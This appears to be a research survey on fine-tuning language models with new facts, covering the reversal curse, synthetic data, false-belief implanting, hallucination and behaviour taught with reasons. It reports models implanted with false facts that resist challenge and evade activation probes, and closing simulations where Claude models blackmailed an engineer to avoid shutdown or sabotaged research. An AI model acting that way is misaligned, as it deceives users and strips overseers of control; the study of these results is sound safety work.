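Paraphrasing a fact doesn't help a model answer reverse questions if every version keeps the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of 30 facts always gave the name first, and another always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

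Given a description, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and never if the name had come first. In the second case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger training sets didn't help, nor did adding other facts in both orders as examples. Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in how training stores the fact.

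The same effect seems to occur in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could name their child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private people, but Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

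The reversal curse comes from the usual left-to-right training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reverse questions. A developer who only wants to add some facts can more simply write each one in both orders.

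### Turning a small source into a large one

Common facts appear on the web in many wordings and orders, but a company's internal manual may state each fact only once. *Synthetic continued pretraining* proposes having a language model rewrite such a source into a much larger body of text, then training on that text with the ordinary pretraining loss. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested this on 265 articles and short books, totalling about 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then prompts GPT-4 Turbo to explain how the members of each pair or group of three are related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the source.

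Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on these tokens, then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the source texts, which it could not consult while answering. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph for the same number of tokens.

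It may seem odd that rewriting can help when it adds no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memorisation, in which training teaches only the relations that the text states outright. If a book links A to B on one page and B to C on another, a model trained on the book learns those two links but not the one between A and C. A synthetic document about A and C states it directly. After $t$ synthetic documents, the share of relations the model knows is roughly

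$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the source states outright, and $C$ is the further share that follows from chains of stated relations. The relations in group $k$ make up a fraction $\mu(k)$ of that further share, and each new document has a chance $a_k$ of supplying any one of them. Relations with a high $a_k$ tend to appear early and obscure ones late, so each additional document adds less. Accuracy can't exceed $p + C$, because rewriting the source can't add facts that don't follow from it. The formula fits the measured scores well, but a curve with this many adjustable quantities could fit many sets of results.

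In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study the text, such as putting the events on a timeline, quizzing itself or drawing an analogy, and then carries out each one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words from each of several methods. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 questions on obscure facts in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial filings.

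| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, questions that only need a fact from the filings |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Source documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |

The generated questions covered slightly more of the SimpleWikiQA answers than Active Reading did, so coverage can't explain the difference. Active Reading's texts were more varied, which agrees with the experiments on biographies. Using a stronger model to generate the data didn't help. With a version of Active Reading that specified the kind of test, the 8B model scored 66.3% when trained on data it had generated itself and 62.3% when a 70B model generated the data.

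These gains take four billion words of text for 3,449 questions, or over a million words per question, although the source documents also contain many facts that the test doesn't cover. So much text is needed because the model has to be able to recall a fact from many different starting points. The fact itself contains little information, since even an unfamiliar full name takes only a few dozen bits to specify.

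Facts also interfere with one another. When Lin, Berges and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions fell sharply. Some errors were near misses, as when a model was asked who won an award in 2010 and named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Accuracy recovered after they raised the learning rate thirtyfold and made about half of the training data ordinary pretraining text. They don't know why the pretraining text helps.

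With these changes they trained an 8B model on a trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, mixed with as much ordinary text. The model went through all of this text four times, for eight trillion tokens in total, so the fine-tuning was effectively pretraining. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, almost level with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, which has more common facts, it rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%.

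### Questions and answers or documents

Most developers who fine-tune a model have far less text than this. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, studied datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, using Google's Gemini 1.5 models. When they fine-tuned Gemini on chats in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, a judge model could match 96.3% of its responses to the right tone. But after fine-tuning on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, Gemini answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

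Zhao and colleagues then trained nearly 700 models to find out why. They varied the number and type of facts and the format of the examples, while keeping the amount of text per fact at about 10,000 characters. Every test question was one that the model could answer reliably when the relevant information was in the prompt. Several differences between the two original experiments turned out to matter:

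- Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. Choosing among ten tones takes only a few bits, while the articles contained hundreds of facts.
- Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models usually got the order of magnitude right and the number wrong, for instance giving 912 donors where the training data had 578.
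- Question-and-answer examples worked much better than articles. They even did better when the test was to fill in a blank in an article.

It made little difference whether the facts concerned the outside world or a persona the model was supposed to adopt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching a style and teaching facts are not fundamentally different. That seems right about the training process, but the two still differ in practice, because most bodies of knowledge contain many separate facts and a style usually doesn't.

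Using the facts was harder than stating them. Models trained on questions and answers did poorly when a problem needed a fact as an intermediate step. Training on worked examples of such problems helped, but accuracy stayed fairly low, and models trained this way were worse at answering direct questions.

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about format. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe training models on Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. For comparison, they turned each set of documents into chats. Claude wrote a question for each document, and the document, lightly reworded, became the answer. Every type of document gave better results than its chat version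 on tests of factual recall and hallucination. On open-ended questions about values, which are closer to a test of behaviour, the documents were only slightly better.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets the model used to learning true information from documents, whereas it mostly learns from chats how to use that information. A chat in which the assistant states a fact the model has never seen could teach it that fact, but could equally teach it that the assistant makes things up on this subject. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier observation that training on unknown facts can make a model invent others. But it is still a hypothesis, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

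The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different things. In the sample Zhao and colleagues print, the "article" is itself an assistant's answer to a user and has more than a dozen numbers in two paragraphs, while their question-and-answer examples ask about one fact at a time. Kutasov and colleagues put a whole document into the assistant's answer, so their chat data had few of the advantages of short questions. They also trained on general chats after the documents, which gave their model a separate chance to learn how to answer.

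The amount of data probably matters too. In the Active Reading experiments, training on generated questions worked well at small scales, but accuracy stopped improving as the amount of text grew, while more varied documents kept raising it. Zhao and colleagues expect different trends for training sets large enough to amount to continued pretraining. For a few dozen facts and little computation, short questions and answers are the better choice. With more computation, varied documents look better on this evidence, perhaps with some questions mixed in.

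### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A false fact is a good test of how well training has worked, because the model can't have learned it elsewhere and often has to override something it already knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 facts. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without them the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

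The model used the new temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. These tests correspond to the highest of the four grades. However, the training documents also discussed the consequences of each false fact, so some of what looks like inference may have been in them.

Slocum and colleagues then told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. In another test, they had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The fine-tuned model kept to its answer for most facts. A model that had the false fact only in its prompt also used it in new tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Letting a fine-tuned Qwen model reason for longer made almost no difference. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common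 advice and still chose 450°F.

Implanting worked less well when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Tests on the model's activations gave mixed results. A classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones labelled most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter classifier, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible. Even its correct detections may depend on some quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their using more words of surprise than ordinary text. So the models' behaviour is stronger evidence than their activations that training stored the facts in much the same way as other knowledge.

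*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model believe facts in its prompt just as firmly, by training it on documents that agree with whatever facts the prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts more easily in long arguments than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

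Models fine-tuned on documents that begin and end with a notice that the content is fictional still tend to treat the central claims as true, an effect known as negation neglect. In one set of tests, they identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. A likely reason is that the notice makes up a small part of the loss, while the rest of the document trains the model to predict text in which the claims are true.

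### Fine-tuning or retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the weights. In an experiment called Facts100, Raghavendra and colleagues compared RAG with fine-tuning on 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining. Each event came with a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a multi-hop question, such as who that artist's father is.

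They tested the base model and a version they had fine-tuned on older multi-hop questions, which contained none of the new events. To teach an event, they used the direct question as the prompt and a description of the event with the answer as the response. To imitate perfect retrieval, they put the description of the event in the prompt.

| Method | Base model, direct | Base model, multi-hop | Version trained on multi-hop questions, direct | Version trained on multi-hop questions, multi-hop |
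|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Continued pretraining on the events | 35% | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| SFT on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |
| SFT and event in the prompt | 100% | 51% | 100% | 71% |

After SFT, the direct questions are a weak test of knowledge because they were also the training prompts, so a model can answer them by repeating a training example. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns of a related problem, that SFT on questions and answers can improve a score by teaching the form of the task as well as its content.

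The multi-hop questions are more informative. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but much of the difference between their two models existed before either had learned anything new. SFT on the events raised multi-hop accuracy by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-trained model, and with 100 questions those gains are practically the same. The reasoning training made a much larger difference when the event was in the prompt, where the gains were 22 and 44 points. It seems to have taught the model to use information in the prompt more than to store information in its weights.

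The low scores for continued pretraining are consistent with the results for EntiGraph and Active Reading, because Raghavendra and colleagues trained for three passes on the bare event descriptions, without the rewriting that those two methods use. Both methods narrow the gap with retrieval, as the next table shows. EntiGraph's comparison uses a real search system, while the other comparisons in the table supply the right document directly.

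| Questions and model | Before | Trained on the facts | Document in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts100 multi-hop, version trained on multi-hop questions | 27% | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Articles and short books, Llama 3 8B with EntiGraph | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| SimpleWikiQA, Llama 3.1 8B with Active Reading | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% | not reported |
| All of FinanceBench, Llama 3.1 8B with Active Reading | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% | not reported |

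Training matched having the document in the prompt only on SimpleWikiQA, and even there the comparison favored training because the model given the documents was a small base model. A 70B assistant model given the same documents scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning about the filings, training did much worse than having the document in the prompt. Retrieval is also easier to keep up to date, because replacing a document takes no training.

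Retrieval has drawbacks too, since it needs a search system and lengthens the prompt for every answer. It also depends on the search finding the right document. This works well for a question about a named company's revenue, but a request for smart-oven code may never trigger a search for baking temperatures, because it doesn't mention them. Putting knowledge into the weights is easiest to justify for tasks like this, where the model can use it without a search.

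## Why training on unknown facts causes hallucination

Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't already learned can make it hallucinate, which means giving plausible but false answers, about other facts, including ones it used to get right. This probably has two separate causes. Learning new facts can interfere with the recall of similar old ones, and examples that go beyond what the model has learned can train it to give an answer when it should respond "I don't know".

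### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To study this, researchers must first establish what the model knew before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a method called SLiCK that prompts the model with each question many times, each time after a different set of worked examples, and sorts the question by how reliably the model answers correctly.

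The table gives the four categories and the share of questions in each. The shares come from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, in which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later sorted 3,530 questions this way for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. The questions were about facts such as which country a place is in or what language a book is written in.

| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
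|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most likely answer is right every time | 46.6% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most likely answer is right some of the time | 32.4% |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most likely answer is never right, but random sampling sometimes gives the right one | 5.3% |
| Unknown | It never gives the right answer | 15.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short questions and answers, varying the share of Unknown examples. The model learned these much more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, it hallucinated more on other questions, roughly in proportion to how many it had learned.

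The slow learning of unknown facts is to be expected, because each appears in only one example, while the question-and-answer format appears in all of them.

Models learn the unknown facts late in training, so Gekhman and colleagues could avoid most of the harm by stopping early. They also replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer many test questions, and its accuracy on the rest no longer fell with longer training.

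### First the format, then the facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, leaving out the two categories in between. They tested the model on a set of HighlyKnown facts held out from fine-tuning. The facts are largely unrelated, so learning one shouldn't help with another. Accuracy on the known training facts therefore measures whether the model has learned the format, and accuracy on the held-out facts measures how much of its old knowledge it can still use.

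Within one or two passes over the data, the model learned the format and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at about 93%. As it then slowly learned the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. The decline stopped once the model had learned nearly all of the unknown facts.

When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. So the unknown facts caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern but lost less accuracy, ending at about 85% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

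Accuracy fell more on less securely known facts. The small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts outside the training set fell from about 64% to 43%. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. Accuracy on them fell from about 16% to 14% after training on the mixture, but to 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts did worse overall than one trained on MaybeKnown facts. A developer who trains a model only on facts it reliably recalls may therefore make it worse at recalling facts it previously got right only some of the time.

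Kaplan and colleagues then trained only some of the small model's weights. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and probably store many of the model's facts.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| One part of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
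| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without any unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers avoided nearly all of the damage, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. This is useful for a developer who wants to teach a format and doesn't care about the facts in the examples, but not for one who wants to add knowledge, because across all these versions the model forgot more when it learned more. According to an appendix in the paper, however, training the whole attention block doesn't prevent forgetting, and the only thing that does is training a single matrix within it. This contradicts the 93.1% in the table.

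### Three explanations

The best-known explanation is that the model learns to guess. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarised. He described a model's knowledge as a network of facts, and fine-tuning as learning to turn those facts into answers. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model has already learned this fact, the example teaches it to state what it has learned. Another example might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model has never learned about *Solo*, this example teaches it to produce a title anyway. Both answers are correct, so checking the training data for errors wouldn't help, and the people who write the examples would have to find out which facts the model has already learned.

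Gao (2021) had made a similar point in the forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that imitates a better-informed person has to guess what it doesn't know, but it learns to act as confidently as that person.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates Schulman's argument and adds that the harm depends on how the model generalises. The example does no harm if the model just memorises that the film is called *Solo*, but if it learns that such questions always get an answer, it will make answers up.

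Readers of Goldberg's note raised two good objections. The first is that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, so it may teach the model about *Solo*, leaving it no need to guess. But a single example seldom teaches a fact well enough for the model to use it when the wording changes. The second is that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, the SFT models hallucinated less than the base models. SFT can reduce hallucination overall, for example by teaching a model to stick to the question, even if the unknown facts in its data increase it.

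Another possible explanation is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. If so, the damage should be spread evenly across the old facts and grow with the number of new facts, whatever the new facts are about.

Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, interference. The weights that store a new fact also help store similar old facts, so changing them to teach the model about one town may alter its answers about another.

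### Testing the explanations with invented places

To compare the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places, assigned each to a real country, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to name the country. Some places had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were new to the model, so they should do about equal harm if the guessing or capacity explanation is right. If the interference explanation is right, the realistic names should do more harm.

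The model's accuracy on held-out facts about real places fell by 39 points after training on a million places with realistic names, but by about 4 points after training on a million places with random identifiers. It learned all the new facts in both cases, which is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least for a million short facts.

In another test with 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities.

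| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains why similarity should matter. Suppose the language model represents each place $x$ by a list of numbers $k_x$, and stores all its facts in one matrix that converts these lists into a score for every country. A training step on a new place $j$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by approximately

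$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the output direction for country $y$, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of these directions, weighted by the model's current predictions for place $j$. The angle brackets are dot products, which measure overlap.

When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for Greece as the location of Milan also rises, in proportion to how much its representations of the two names overlap. One such change rarely matters, but after thousands of them another country may score higher than Italy. Facts whose correct answer scores only slightly above the alternatives should be lost first, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a qualitative account. It correctly predicts which kinds of names do more harm, but it does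 not predict how many points accuracy will fall.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that the model learns to guess. A model could learn to guess only about things with names like those in its training examples, and "Loc_fcfb46ee" is easy to tell apart from "Milan". The held-out set also contains only facts that the model reliably knew, so it can't show whether the model has become more willing to make something up when it has no answer, which is the case Schulman was mainly concerned with.

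Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs of something like guessing. They first taught a model the birth year, death year, university and subject of study of many invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four details, but the questions about one detail, such as the subject of study, covered only people the model had never encountered. The model's accuracy on that detail fell by more than half for the people it did know.

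When answering, the fine-tuned model paid less attention to the person's name than a model trained only on known facts did. It seemed to rely more on the rest of the question, but without the name, "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" shows only that the answer should be a field of study. The harm also spread more easily to questions that shared words with the training questions, which agrees with the results for realistic names.

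Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the errors. The added examples didn't include the test facts, so the model must still have stored many of the facts it had been getting wrong, and fine-tuning had only made them harder to recall.

### Self-distillation

If interference causes the damage, a developer might prevent it by holding the model's other predictions in place while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then continued training on both known and unknown facts with the loss

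$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss. At each token, $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ have moved from the teacher's probabilities $p_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Kaplan and colleagues also adjusted both sets of probabilities with a temperature of 0.5, which gives the most likely tokens more influence on the loss.

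The model can still learn new facts under this penalty, even though the teacher wasn't trained on them. Ignoring the temperature, with $\lambda = 1$ the total loss on a token is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and a distribution that puts 100% on the training answer. Suppose the teacher gives Bergadena a 60% chance of being in Italy, 36% in Spain and 4% in Greece, and the training answer is Greece. The loss is then lowest at 52% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 18% for Spain. Greece is now the model's first choice, and Italy and Spain stay in the same ratio. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing Greece towards 100%.

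With self-distillation, held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. Methods that limit changes to the weights helped much less. LoRA, for example, ended at 83.4%. These methods restrict the overall size or form of the change, but even a small change can do harm if it alters the scores of competing answers. In a related test with invented places, holding the teacher's 76 most likely tokens in place at each position was enough, while holding 76 random tokens had no benefit.

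The gains from self-distillation were less clear on general instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. But accuracy under ordinary SFT had risen before it fell, so it ended only 2.6 points below the base model's, a difference of about six of the test's 229 questions.

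### Removing claims the model cannot recall

A developer can also limit the training responses to claims that the base model has already learned, which is called knowledge-aligned SFT. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on 3,468 examples written by volunteers, using Qwen3-4B as the base model.

Their own method, Recall Rewrite, first breaks each response into separate claims. A stronger model writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known.

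Becker and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The score in the table is the average share of supported claims per biography, and a refusal counts as 100%.

| Training responses | Score | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.1 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Base model's own answers | 33.4 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
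| Base model's own answers, fact-checked | 39.9 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Original, without low-confidence claims | 43.1 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite more than doubled the score, but most of the gain comes from refusals. If the model trained on the original responses had refused to write about 252 people chosen at random and answered as before about everyone else, its score would have risen from 34.1 to about 67 without any biography becoming more accurate. Excluding refusals, the average is about 52 for Recall Rewrite and 34 for the original data. Some of that difference probably comes from the Recall Rewrite model answering about better-known people.

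Nearly all the refusals, though, concerned people about whom the model trained on the original responses had made false claims. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while the number of supported claims fell much less. This may be a good trade for a user who can't check the answers.

The Recall Rewrite model also refused too often on other tests. One test mixes ordinary questions with questions about things that don't exist. The model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% when trained on the original data, but also about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in the format test IFEval, most of them creative-writing tasks.

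Removing claims to which the base model assigned low probability gave a smaller gain. Compared with the model trained on the original data, the resulting model made about a third fewer unsupported claims and about as many supported ones, and it refused no more often. So the benefit of knowledge-aligned data does not come only from caution. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) proposes keeping weakly supported claims in the data but adding a loss term that lowers the model's confidence in them.

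The best evidence for guessing comes from an experiment by Becker and colleagues that varied only the share of known claims. Each training set had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and the same 302 refusals.

| Known claims, as a share of the claims that require knowledge | Refusals out of 500 | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

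All three models were trained on the same examples of refusing, but only the one whose other training answers kept to known claims refused often. The other two were trained on many answers that went beyond the base model's knowledge, and apparently learned to answer regardless. Interference can't easily explain such a large change in how often a model refuses. The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the responses with fewer known claims were also shorter, but the result is what Schulman's argument predicts.

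Schulman proposed including examples of admitting uncertainty in SFT, then using RL to teach the model when to do so. The published versions of Olmo 3 allow a rough check of this. On the same biography test, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to answer about 9 people after SFT, 200 after preference tuning and 229 after RL. The share of claims that were supported rose from 30.7% to 51.8%, while the number of supported claims went from 4,638 to 4,860. Later training made this model more cautious without reducing the amount of correct information it gave, though most of the change came from preference tuning rather than RL.

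## Behaviour taught by examples and by reasons

A few thousand examples can teach a model to behave well in similar situations, but they don't determine what it will do in different ones. Good behaviour carries over more widely when the training responses also give reasons for it, or when the model is first trained on documents that give those reasons. Most of the evidence comes from simulated dilemmas, though, and models often recognise these as tests.

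### One set of examples, many rules

Any set of examples fits more than one rule. Schulman's example about the film *Solo* fits both "give the correct title" and "always give a title".

If two rules produce the same responses to every training prompt, they have the same loss, so the loss can't favour one over the other. Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of what happens then. For two rules $A$ and $B$ and training data $D$,

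$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

When both rules predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If a model starts out nine times as likely to adopt $A$ as $B$, it is still nine times as likely after any number of such examples. A language model doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the formula suggests that a developer can influence the result by adding to the examples something that only the intended rule predicts, or by changing the odds before fine-tuning starts.

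Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the second way in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These chats fit a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

Before this fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the base model on different synthetic documents. Each set discussed a model spec, a description of how a developer wants a model to behave. One spec based the cheese preferences on affordability and the other based them on pro-American values. Both copies then trained on the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

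Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats helped bring out a general value even though they were only about cheese. The experiment made this easy for the model because the specs explicitly linked the cheeses to the value. A developer who wants a model to be honest, for example, has to make a much less obvious connection between the training examples and the situations that matter.

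### Stating the rule in the response

A developer can also put the intended rule into the training responses. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 150 simple mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box. They wanted the model to box its final answer to every question, whatever the subject. This stood in for habits a developer might want, such as a customer-service assistant always saying which company it works for.

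They then asked the model for things like gift ideas, facts and technical help. In some versions of the training data, every response began with the same added sentence.

| Training responses | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 10.3% |
| Starting with a statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
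| Starting with "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| Starting with "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Starting with other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

The model trained on the solutions alone learned to box its answers mostly in mathematics. Adding the statement nearly always extended the habit to other subjects, even when the boxed answer itself didn't count towards the loss. A simple explanation is that the model learns to write the statement and then acts consistently with it. The model also became more likely to box its answer when de la Fuente and Conmy wrote the statement into the start of a response themselves.

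The irrelevant sentences weaken this explanation, because the most effective one produced most of the effect without mentioning boxes. De la Fuente and Conmy don't know why, but suggest it may lead the model to treat any prompt as a problem that needs a formatted answer. Or any fixed opening may work as a cue. Every training response with that opening ends in a box, so if the model starts its gift ideas the same way, it may also end them with a box. This would explain why every added sentence helped, but not why some helped much more than others.

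The statement about boxing also isn't a reason in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't explain why anyone would want boxed answers. But it includes the word "always", which the rule "box answers in mathematics" doesn't imply. So the experiment is better evidence that stating a rule's scope helps than that justifying the rule does.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic has tested the effect of reasons on more serious behaviour. Its *Agentic misalignment* (2025) described simulations in which models working as autonomous agents sometimes took harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known simulation, a model finds out that an engineer plans to shut it down and can blackmail the engineer to prevent this. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

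Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good behaviour used ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

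They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. The table shows how often it took a misaligned action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of correct conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About as much data, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
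| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice on users' dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

The first set of examples consisted of about 10,000 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave by giving it a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the remaining examples helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests.

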